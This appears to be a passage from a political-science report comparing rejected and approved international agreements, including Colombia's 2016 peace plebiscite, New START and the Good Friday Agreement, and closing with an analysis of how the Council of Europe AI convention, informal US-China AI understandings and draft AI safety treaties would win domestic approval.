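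Opponents of the agreement also campaigned against its provisions on women's rights. In August 2016, thousands of parents and churchgoers had marched against a leaflet on sexual diversity that the education ministry had drafted for schools. Opponents linked the leaflet to the agreement's provisions and warned that a Yes vote would impose "gender ideology" on Colombian families.

Basset doubts that religious voters were decisive. Churches disagreed about the agreement, and the largest one on the No side was already close to Uribe. The places where Christian candidates had done well in 2014 were not those where No did well in 2016. That comparison would miss Catholics and anyone else who worried about the issue but had not voted for a Christian candidate, but it still makes it unlikely that this campaign explains most of the shift since 2014.

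### The storm and the missing voters

Hurricane Matthew brought heavy rain and floods to the Caribbean coast, which had voted strongly for Santos in 2014 and favoured Yes in 2016. Dávalos and colleagues think the low turnout there may have been decisive. Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues estimate that Yes would have gained 271,000 votes, five times the national margin, in the coastal department of Atlántico alone if turnout there had matched 2014's.

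The weather was only one reason that people stayed at home. Local politicians on the coast had brought out voters for Santos in 2014, when their own influence depended on the result. They had less to gain from the plebiscite and did less work for it. Santos's side also lost almost 200,000 votes in Valle del Cauca, on the other side of the country, which the storm cannot explain. Yes probably lost more than 54,000 votes because of the storm, but the storm does not account for the whole loss of 1.5 million.

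### Misleading claims

A few days after the vote, Juan Carlos Vélez, who had managed the No campaign, told the newspaper *La República* that his side had wanted people to vote angry. Foreign consultants had advised him to stop explaining the agreement and concentrate on making people indignant. Radio advertisements for richer listeners attacked impunity and a planned tax reform, while those for poorer listeners focused on subsidies. On the coast, the campaign warned that Colombia would become another Venezuela. The interview caused a scandal, and Vélez left Uribe's party.

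Some of the No side's claims were false. A member of Congress suggested on television that pensioners would lose 7 per cent of their pensions, though the agreement did not change the pension system. In December 2016 the Council of State, Colombia's highest administrative court, wrote that campaigners had given voters a "total misrepresentation" of many key parts of the agreement. The court wrote this when it agreed to hear a lawsuit against the result, not in a final judgment.

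Neither Vélez nor the court measured how many people changed their vote because of a false claim. Emotional advertising is not always misleading, and the complaint about impunity was about terms that were actually in the agreement. Basset warns against blaming the defeat on lies or irrational voters, because that gives the government an excuse to ignore people with genuine grievances.

### The revised agreement

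The defeat froze the disarmament timetable. Santos had no plan for a No vote, but the Constitutional Court had already ruled that a rejection would not prevent the government from seeking approval another way. The government and the FARC kept their ceasefire. On 7 October Santos won the Nobel Peace Prize, and throughout the month Colombians held demonstrations demanding a new agreement. The No leaders had ended the campaign calling for a better deal rather than no deal, which made it awkward for them to refuse to negotiate.

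The government met with Uribe and other opponents, then took their proposals to Havana. The government and the FARC announced a new text on 12 November. It required the FARC to list all its assets and hand them over to compensate victims. The text defined more precisely where convicted guerrillas would live and how their movements would be restricted, and it removed foreign judges from the special court. It stated that the agreement would respect private property and replaced much of the gender language that churches had disliked.

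The opponents' main demands were that the FARC accept ordinary prison sentences and give up its seats in Congress. The FARC refused both, and Uribe called the changes it did accept inadequate. Even so, the plebiscite defeat led to concessions that the government's negotiators had not obtained in four years. In Putnam's terms, the defeat made it credible that the original agreement could not pass.

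Santos did not risk another plebiscite. The Senate approved the new agreement by 75 votes to none on 29 November, and the lower house approved it the next day. Centro Democrático boycotted the vote. The procedure was legal, but Botero thinks it left the agreement seriously lacking in legitimacy. For four years the government had insisted that the people must decide. Even some supporters of the peace process thought that only another plebiscite or an elected assembly could overrule the first vote.

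Public opinion was more favourable to negotiation than Uribe's boycott suggested. In a Gallup poll after the plebiscite, 73 per cent preferred talks to a military solution, up from 57 per cent in August. But people who wanted the talks to succeed did not necessarily accept the new terms or the way Santos had got them approved.

### Legal protection and the Duque government

Congress and the courts then tried to protect the agreement from future governments. A constitutional amendment required all state authorities to carry out the agreement in good faith until August 2030, the end of the third full presidential term after it was signed. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in October 2017, though officials could still choose how to meet their obligations. Earlier that year, the Court had removed the government's power, under a special procedure, to block Congress's changes to the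 bills that put the agreement into effect.

In 2018 Iván Duque of Centro Democrático won the presidency after promising to change the agreement without scrapping it. In March 2019 he objected to six of the 159 articles in the law governing the special court. The lower house rejected his objections by a wide margin. A majority of senators also voted against them, and the Constitutional Court ruled that this majority was large enough. Duque signed the law in June.

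By then the FARC had disarmed and its party had taken its seats in Congress, so reopening the central bargain would have been difficult and dangerous. Duque's restraint could mean that the agreement had gained some legitimacy among its opponents, but it could equally mean that Congress and the Court left him little choice.

### Implementation after ten years

The agreement put the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, in charge of monitoring progress. The institute tracks 578 commitments. Its figures show that Colombia had fully carried out 33 per cent of them by May 2024, according to the Atlantic Council, and 36 per cent by the agreement's tenth anniversary, according to MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026). Gustavo Petro, a left-wing president who supported the agreement, governed for most of the time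 between those counts, so its opponents are not solely responsible for the slow progress.

Land reform is especially far behind. By June 2026 the government had delivered almost 370,000 of the promised 3 million hectares, according to a United Nations (2026) report, and new owners had received final titles to only 114,000. It had done better at giving titles to existing occupants, completing 4.1 million of 7 million hectares. Rural poverty, on a measure that includes schooling and living conditions, fell from 38.6 per cent in 2018 to 22.4 per cent in 2025, though the agreement may not account for all of the decline.

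The agreement ended the war with the FARC but not the violence. More than 500 former fighters have been murdered since they laid down their arms. Guerrillas who rejected the agreement, and other armed groups, have taken over territory that the FARC left. In April 2026 one of these groups set off a bomb on a main road in Cauca and killed 21 civilians.

In June 2026 Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing critic of the agreement, won the presidency by less than one percentage point. Before he took office, Petro's government extended the term of the agreement's oversight commission to the end of 2031. Europa Press' *De la Espriella carga contra el Acuerdo de Paz con las FARC* (2026) reports that the new president attacked the agreement on its tenth anniversary, and MercoPress reports that his government considers it a mistake. The constitutional duty to carry out the agreement in good faith covers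 his whole term. Courts can strike down a law that breaks the agreement, but would find it much harder to make an unwilling government buy and distribute the remaining 2.6 million hectares.

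## What separates rejected agreements from approved ones

Opponents organised against all four of the failed agreements, but failures alone can't show whether that opposition made them fail. If opponents organise against almost every important agreement, then almost all the approved ones faced organised opposition too. The same problem applies to unpopular leaders, secret talks and the other usual explanations.

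Three approved agreements are useful comparisons because each divided opinion and resembles one of the failures. The Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START under Democratic presidents, as it did the test ban treaty. Voters on Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement, like voters on Colombia's peace agreement, had to decide whether to accept leniency for members of armed groups.

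### The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Reagan administration began the negotiations and the first Bush administration signed the treaty, according to Clinton's *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote* (1997). The United States signed it on 13 January 1993, a week before Clinton took office, and the Senate did not vote on it for more than four years.

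Jesse Helms, who later kept the test ban treaty in his committee, also opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, as did the Heritage Foundation. In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published the day before the vote, Moore (1997) accused the administration of putting "immense pressure" on Senate leaders and thought the treaty's opponents were winning the argument.

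The administration had spent months negotiating conditions with sceptical senators. They settled on 28, which Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) describes as covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern". One of them required a search warrant before international inspectors could enter a site without the owner's consent. Helms's draft resolution also contained five conditions that supporters considered fatal, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Supporters had the simple majority they needed to remove all five.

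On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* shows that all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. Opponents fell eight votes short of the 34 they needed to block it.

Enough other countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect on 29 April whatever the Senate did, so a No vote would only have left the United States outside it. The treaty also required little that the country was not already doing, since Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

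### New START, 2010

President Obama and President Medvedev of Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and restored mutual inspections, which had lapsed in December 2009. Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* notes that the negotiators had tried to avoid controversy. The treaty used familiar verification methods, left the United States free to develop missile defences, and did not require either country to destroy any warheads.

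Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve New START. Republican senators largely left the bargaining to Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, reports that officials contacted or met him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. In May 2010 Obama promised them $80 billion over ten years, which the Arms Control Association counts as an increase of $10 billion. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he raised the total to about $85 billion. *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports well over $100 billion more for new missiles and bombers.

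Kyl opposed the treaty anyway. He compared the American negotiators to a customer who tells a car dealer, "I'm not leaving here until I buy a car" (The Moscow Times, *US Poised to Ratify New START*, 2010). The administration kept its spending promises and found another Republican sponsor, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Five former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty in a newspaper article. Senators also added statements on missile defence and modernisation to the resolution of approval. Johnny Isakson, a Republican from Georgia, thanked the treaty's managers for these additions (Congressional Record, 2010).

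After more than twenty hearings and briefings, the Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with thirteen Republicans voting for it. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the treaty received the fewest Yes votes of any approved pact of its kind. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion for the weapons complex Obama spent because of the treaty. He accepted that the complex needed money, so he might have spent part of it anyway, but he said the total was more than he would have chosen.

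### The Good Friday Agreement, 1998

The British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998, after three decades of violence that killed about 3,500 people. It set up an elected assembly in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Northern Ireland would remain British unless a majority of its people chose otherwise. In return for sharing power, unionists gained a change to the Irish constitution, which had claimed the whole island.

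The agreement also released convicted members of armed groups early, the part many people found hardest to accept. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), then the second-largest unionist party, had stayed out of the talks and campaigned for a No vote, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *After the Agreement*.

Both parts of Ireland voted on the agreement on 22 May 1998. CAIN's *The 1998 Referendum on The Agreement* records that 71.1 per cent voted Yes in Northern Ireland, on a turnout of 81 per cent. In the Republic, 94.4 per cent approved the constitutional change on a turnout of 56 per cent. A simple majority was legally enough, but the Los Angeles Times' *Northern Ireland Vote Embraces Peace Accord* reported that even supporters thought the agreement needed a larger majority to work in such a divided society.

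An exit poll reported in The Herald's *People of Ulster cross the divide* found that 99 per cent of Catholics had voted Yes and that Protestants had split almost evenly. On those figures, Catholic voters supplied almost all of the margin of victory. The DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, claimed that most unionists had voted No. Nobody could check this because officials counted all the ballots together.

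Many of the losers were still prepared to accept the result. In another exit poll, reported in The Irish Times' *Historic day blemished by low poll*, 69 per cent of No voters said that if the agreement passed, the new assembly's members should try to make it work. This is unusually direct evidence of domestic legitimacy, because it comes from opponents and was gathered before the agreement had been tested. The DUP later became the largest unionist party, and in 2007 it entered government with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, but only after the assembly had been suspended for five years and a further agreement had changed some of the rules.

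### The seven agreements compared

| Agreement and result | Approval rule | Main parties | Time from text to vote | Who bore the costs | Other side equally bound? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejected** | | | | | | |
| Kyoto Protocol, no vote | Two thirds of the Senate | Both against a treaty that exempted developing countries | Never voted on | Energy producers and users, heavy industry | No | In force from 2005 without the US |
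| Test ban, 48–51 | Two thirds of the Senate | Democrats for, Republicans against | 3 years | Nuclear weapons programme | Yes | Not in force; US has not resumed testing |
| European Constitution, 45% Yes in France, 38% in the Netherlands | Simple majority in each referendum, and every member state | Most leaders for; French Socialists split | 7 months | Widely spread; voters feared for jobs and national control | Yes | Most of it returned in the Lisbon Treaty |
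| Colombian peace agreement, 49.8% Yes | Simple majority, with a minimum Yes vote | Government parties for, Uribe's party against | 5½ weeks | Victims, who had to accept lighter sentences; taxpayers | No, the two sides had different duties | Congress approved a revised text |
| **Approved** | | | | | | |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 74–26 | Two thirds of the Senate | Democrats for, Republicans split | 4 years | Armed forces; chemical companies, which accepted inspections | Yes | US destroyed its stockpile by 2023 |
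| New START, 71–26 | Two thirds of the Senate | Democrats for, most Republicans against | 8 months | Taxpayers, through the modernisation programme | Yes | Expired in 2026 |
| Good Friday Agreement, 71% Yes in the north, 94% in the south | Simple majority in each referendum | Most for; unionists split | 6 weeks | Victims, who saw prisoners freed early | No, the two sides had different duties | Repeated suspensions, but still in effect |

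### Five explanations tested

Whether an agreement was negotiated in secret explains very little about whether it was approved. The European Constitution came from the most open process of the seven and was rejected in France and the Netherlands, while New START and the Good Friday Agreement were negotiated behind closed doors and approved. Who takes part may matter more. Most of Northern Ireland's parties had helped write the agreement, which gave them a reason to campaign for it. The DUP and, in Colombia, Uribe's party had not helped write their countries' agreements, and both campaigned against them.

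A leader's unpopularity does not seem to explain why agreements are rejected. Santos and Chirac were both struggling, but Obama won his vote weeks after heavy election losses, and Clinton won one treaty vote and lost another. *Agenda Control in EU Referendum Campaigns* (Atikcan 2017) provides better evidence, from eleven referendums on EU treaties in six countries. Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001, when their government's popularity was 60 per cent, and approved it a year later, when the government's popularity was 30 per cent. They rejected the Lisbon Treaty when it was 32 per cent and approved the treaty when it was 10. On Atikcan's figures, governments averaged 44 per cent popularity in the five referendums they lost and 39 per cent in the six they won.

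Organised opposition existed in all seven cases, so its presence cannot separate the rejected agreements from the approved ones. Its size can, but that comes close to restating the result. Kyl had 42 senators against the test ban before the debate began, but only 26 voted against New START. *Politicizing International Cooperation* (De Vries, Hobolt and Walter, 2021) argues that public discontent threatens international agreements only when politicians mobilise it and an election or referendum lets people express it. The paper cites surveys from 23 countries to show how much discontent politicians can mobilise. In 2013, 68 per cent of respondents agreed that international bodies should be able to enforce solutions to problems such as pollution, but 48 per cent also thought that international organisations took too much power from national governments. People with such mixed views can be persuaded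 in either direction.

Unequal obligations do not consistently separate rejected agreements from approved ones. They hurt Kyoto, because senators had named the exemption for developing countries as a reason to refuse. But the test ban and the European Constitution applied the same rules to every member and were still rejected, and the Good Friday Agreement was approved although its two sides had very different duties. Equal limits can also look unfair. New START's opponents complained that it did not limit short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had ten times as many as the United States.

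Most surprisingly, switching between a simple majority and a two-thirds threshold would not have changed any of the results if the votes had stayed the same. The test ban won less than half the Senate, and the European and Colombian agreements lost under simple majority rule. The three approved agreements all won more than two thirds of the votes. The unanimity rule did matter in Europe, because it let two countries block a treaty for all 25.

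The two-thirds rule still mattered, because the votes would not have stayed the same under a simple majority rule. Kyl could aim for just 34 senators in 1999 because that was enough to block the test ban treaty, and some Republicans might have behaved differently if their votes could have decided the result. The rule also kept Kyoto from coming to a vote. Under a simple majority rule, Obama could have passed New START without any Republicans and would have had far less reason to bargain with Kyl. In these cases, the rule's effect on what presidents had to concede for approval, and on whether they sought it, is easier to see than its effect on the outcome of a vote.

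### What seven cases cannot show

The approved cases can show that a feature doesn't always lead to rejection, but it may still reduce support. An unpopular leader, for example, might reduce support for every agreement by three percentage points but change the result only in the closest votes. Colombia's was one of those votes. If 27,000 people had voted yes instead of no, its agreement would be among the approved cases, despite an unpopular president, unequal duties and a powerful opponent.

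The sample also cannot be used to estimate how often agreements fail, because all seven were included for being controversial or important, and the Senate approves most treaties with little argument. The cases are not independent either, since Clinton, Helms, Lott and Kyl each had a part in several of them. Finally, five explanations that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of these.

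### What people expect to happen after a No

The two groups also differ in how much a country stood to lose by refusing. Rejecting the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 would have left the United States outside a working treaty, and rejecting New START in 2010 would have left it without inspections in Russia. Supporters of the Good Friday Agreement could point to thirty years of violence. But a vote against the test ban left the American moratorium on testing in place, and many French and Colombian voters believed they would get a better text. This fits Putnam's emphasis on the consequences of having no agreement. However, a pattern found by searching seven known results may be a coincidence, so the idea needs evidence from elsewhere.

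Walter, Dinas and colleagues, in *Noncooperation by Popular Vote*, tested whether people's votes on an agreement depend on what they expect to happen if it is rejected. In July 2015 the Greek government held a referendum on the terms of an international bailout. Some voters thought a No would force Greece out of the euro, while others thought it would lead to new negotiations and better terms. In a survey taken the day before the vote, people who expected a euro exit were much more likely to vote Yes, especially if they wanted to keep the currency, as most Greeks did.

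A survey like this cannot fully separate cause from effect, because people who have already decided to vote No may persuade themselves that it is safe. Walter and colleagues therefore also studied what happened when Greek banks had to close during the campaign because the European Central Bank refused to increase its support for them. They found that the closure made voters more pessimistic about the consequences of a No and substantially increased the Yes vote, but 61 per cent still voted No.

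When voters reject an agreement, foreign governments must decide whether to offer concessions. Concessions may rescue the agreement but encourage voters elsewhere to demand the same, while refusing them gives up the benefits of cooperation. Voters cannot know in advance which course foreign governments will choose, and each campaign has an interest in offering its own prediction. Walter and colleagues compared the Greek referendum with Irish, Swiss and British ones. In all four, supporters of cooperation expected much worse consequences from a rejection than opponents did.

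The same article counts national referendums on international cooperation since the 1970s and finds that a growing share have gone against it. The increase is partly due to voters turning against cooperation and perhaps partly due to a change in what they are asked, since the count includes votes on leaving existing arrangements, such as Brexit, as well as votes on new ones.

### Why No campaigns have the easier task

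Support for EU treaties often falls during a campaign. Atikcan's explanation is that supporters have to defend the whole text, while opponents can attack any part of it, or something it does not mention, and their arguments can contradict each other. A long treaty on many subjects gives opponents more to attack.

To test this, Atikcan interviewed about 140 campaigners and compared their accounts with changes in the polls. In the first votes on the Maastricht, Nice and Lisbon treaties, and in the French, Dutch and Luxembourg votes on the European Constitution, most Yes campaigners said the No side had the easier job. The Yes campaigners spent their time answering claims about abortion, neutrality or Turkey and seldom got to explain what their country would lose by rejecting the treaty. In those referendums, the No vote was 23 to 50 percentage points higher than in polls taken six to eight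 months earlier.

The Yes side gained the advantage when Danish and Irish voters voted again on treaties they had rejected. Other governments had by then given guarantees or exemptions on the most contentious subjects, so opponents could only question whether the guarantees were worth anything. Yes campaigners could argue that a second No would threaten the country's place in the EU. Campaigners on both sides agreed that the Yes side now had the easier task.

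Repeat votes differ from first votes in other ways, so Ireland's 2012 referendum on the Fiscal Compact, which was held only once, is a useful check. The treaty was short and dealt with government budgets, so the neutrality and anti-abortion groups that usually opposed EU treaties had little to say about it and stayed out. If Ireland rejected the treaty, it would lose access to a new bailout fund, and opponents struggled to explain where else it would find the money. The treaty won 60 per cent of the vote during an economic crisis, when the government's popularity was 23 per cent.

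The interviews are weaker evidence than the results. Campaigners were describing events up to nineteen years old, and those who lost had an obvious reason to say that the winners had an easy campaign. Luxembourg also counts against the idea that breadth leads to rejection. The treaty there was just as long and the Yes side felt just as much on the defensive, but it won with 56.5 per cent of the vote. The Good Friday Agreement was also broad and gave opponents much to attack, and it passed comfortably. Voters may accept a broad agreement, despite the material it gives opponents, if enough of them badly want what it offers.

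### Why hawks win approval more cheaply

A few dozen specialists and party leaders decide most treaty votes in the Senate, so research on referendums does not explain those votes. Kreps and colleagues start from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, which means that voters and legislators trust a president with a reputation for toughness to make peace with an enemy. They argue that a less hawkish president can usually make the same deal but has to give up more to get it approved.

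Their model describes how satisfied a politician is with a given level of military spending:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the same share for its rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. The fraction is the country's share of total military strength, and *g* is how much the politician cares about that strength share. Hawks have a high *g* and doves have a low one.

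Suppose the United States spends 15 per cent and its rival 10 per cent, and a treaty would cut both by a tenth. With a *g* of 0.4 for the dove and 0.9 for the hawk, the formula gives these values:

| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.090 | 1.105 | 1.095 |
| Hawk | 1.390 | 1.405 | 1.382 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both gain from an arms treaty that the rival obeys. If the rival cheats, a hawk is worse off than before, but a dove is still better off, because the dove wanted to spend less on weapons anyway. Most senators know too little about weapons to judge for themselves whether the rival will comply. They can infer that a hawk who signs expects compliance, but a dove might sign without expecting it.

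A hawkish senator who specialises in defence can reassure other senators by endorsing the treaty and ask for something in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not restrict. The endorsement is informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it. The senator would demand more to support a dangerous treaty, because they would lose more from it, so a moderate demand suggests that the treaty is safe.

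Kreps and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of treaties. In 2003 the Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to none, although it had no verification system of its own and John Kerry called it flimsy. New START made similar cuts and had better verification, but Obama had to bargain for months to get it approved. In 1972 Nixon won approval, by 88 votes to 2, for the first agreements to limit long-range missiles, mostly by promising weapons he already wanted. When Jimmy Carter signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, Senator Sam Nunn asked him to raise defence spending by 4 to 5 per cent. Carter reluctantly offered about 4 per cent that December. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the treaty.

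The comparisons are persuasive evidence that some presidents have to concede more than others to win approval, but not about why. Russia invaded Georgia between the Moscow Treaty and New START, which gave senators a new reason for caution under any president. Of fifteen arms control agreements since 1945, Congress approved all nine signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats, a difference small enough to be chance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is not in that count, fits the theory fairly well because Republican presidents negotiated and signed it, although Clinton still had to accept 28 conditions to get it through the Senate.

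### Polarisation and treaties

In the model, polarisation makes approval harder to win in two ways. It widens the gap between a Democratic president and the senator whose vote decides the result, and it gives the other party more to gain from denying the president a victory. Both effects reduce the cuts that can pass and increase the concessions needed to secure an endorsement.

The voting record supports this, at least for treaties signed by Democrats. About three quarters of Republican senators supported the 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere, and four fifths supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Only 7 per cent voted for the comprehensive test ban in 1999, and about a third for New START. Kerry said of the New START vote that "70 votes is yesterday's 95". But Democrats voted unanimously for Bush's Moscow Treaty in the same period, so the Senate could still agree on arms control.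 Two treaties are also very little evidence for a trend.

Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a senator who distrusts a treaty from one who wants the president to fail, since both demand more and vote No more often. The difference matters because more defence spending may satisfy a senator worried about security but gives a partisan opponent little reason to vote Yes. Kyl, who obtained the money and opposed the treaty, could have been either. A Democratic president who expects many such senators has a strong incentive to avoid the two-thirds vote by using an executive agreement.

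## International AI agreements and the approval each one needs

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty specifically about AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had not entered into force by late October 2026. The United States and China reached understandings on AI in 2026, but these appear to be political commitments, which leaders can make without a vote at home. Researchers have drafted much stricter safety treaties, which would need far more domestic approval because they would limit what companies and armed forces may build.

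### What the Framework Convention covers

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China.

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems and give people significantly affected by a system a way to complain. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses, but the treaty bans none.

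The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so training a powerful new model falls largely outside it. When companies work on their own account, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". This is a duty that each government can define for itself, although critics often call it an exemption for private companies.

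These gaps reflect what the negotiators could get approved at home, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews with people involved. American negotiators insisted from the start that they could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The European Commission wanted companies included by default, as in the AI Act, the EU law it was negotiating at the same time.

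The two sides swapped roles on national security. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover it, so that a government such as China's could not join and then excuse abuses on security grounds. The Commission had no mandate from EU member states to agree to that. In Putnam's terms, the negotiators found where their win-sets overlapped by removing whatever either side could not get approved. Campaign groups objected that the resulting treaty might be little more than symbolic.

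### One ratification in two years

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. As of late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

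France, Germany and the other EU countries are not expected to supply those three. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that only the EU should become a party, because the convention largely overlaps with EU law. That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of them have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The decision allows for EU countries to join separately if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the conference that will oversee the treaty, but that conference will adopt its voting rules only after the treaty enters into force.

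The EU's own approval was easy. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nobody in the conservative, socialist, liberal or green groups voted against. Most of the No votes came from two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists mostly abstained.

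This vote is weak evidence of how the Parliament would treat a more demanding agreement. The EU intends to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, so members were agreeing internationally to rules they had already adopted for the EU, and European companies face few new obligations.

The Biden administration signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but the Dutch database records no ratification or other step by the United States since. The United States therefore has only a signatory's limited duties. Hoxtell notes that the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, whose rules for federal agencies had fitted the treaty well. As with Kyoto, other governments softened the text partly to keep the United States in, but the United States has not become a party.

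If a president asked the Senate for consent, senators could not add reservations of their own, because the treaty permits only one, which lets federal states respect their internal division of powers. Senators could still set conditions on how the president carries out the treaty, as they did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also restricted reservations.

Some websites describe the Council of Europe's AI convention as already in force. A note dated August 2025 on Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), a news story published by the auditing firm BABL AI, wrongly lists Britain, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified, and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. None of the four has ratified, and France has not signed separately. Ukrainian News Agency's headline *Ukraine joins Council of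 Europe convention on AI* misleads less seriously, since the story reports a signature that Ukraine's parliament still had to approve.

### The informal steps of 2026

At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that the dialogue would next meet by November and that the two countries would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. It did not make clear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026),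 but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He left the scope unclear, speaking first of "any military decisions" that AI makes and then only of "major military actions". A missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets might violate the first version but not the second.

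Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of these steps needs a domestic vote in its present form. Leaders can agree to hold talks or state a principle under their ordinary powers. Even a binding agreement on a communication channel may not need a vote. The 1963 memorandum that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow took effect when the two governments signed it, without a Senate vote.

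The Manchester Compact would need approval as a treaty only if governments chose to write it as one. But a promise of disclosure and independent checks has little effect unless companies have to cooperate, and forcing them usually takes legislation. Governments that agree informally on rules for companies may therefore only delay having to persuade their legislators.

### What the draft safety treaties would require

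Two proposals from 2025 give an idea of what a stronger agreement would require. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a treaty that allows advanced AI development under supervision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed an agreement that would stop that development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods.

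Both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and authorities can estimate compute from the chips a developer uses.

| | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | AI safety institutes set a compute threshold; models above it must pass audits | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴ |
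| Other restrictions | Audits of developers' security and management | Ban on research that advances superintelligence or undermines monitoring |
| Inspections | Chip tracking, remote monitoring, routine and short-notice visits | Chip tracking, with inspectors continuously at data centres at first |
| Enforcement | Governments must pause projects that the institutes find too dangerous | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects |
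| Main decision-makers | The institutes | A council led by the United States and China |

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The chip rule would therefore support the training limits by making it slow to break the ban in secret with a small cluster, though it could not prevent every unapproved run above the lower threshold.

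The ban would affect more than a few leading companies. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scholefield and colleagues report that other proposals set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's rescinded order required developers to report training above 10²⁶.

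In both drafts, the limits could change after approval. Scholefield and colleagues want the safety institutes to revise the threshold as training methods improve, because developers will need less compute to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues would require only a small number of governments to agree to changes, so that those governments can act quickly. Both arrangements make technical sense, but a legislator would be voting for an agreement that might later become much stricter, and might reasonably demand another vote before that happened.

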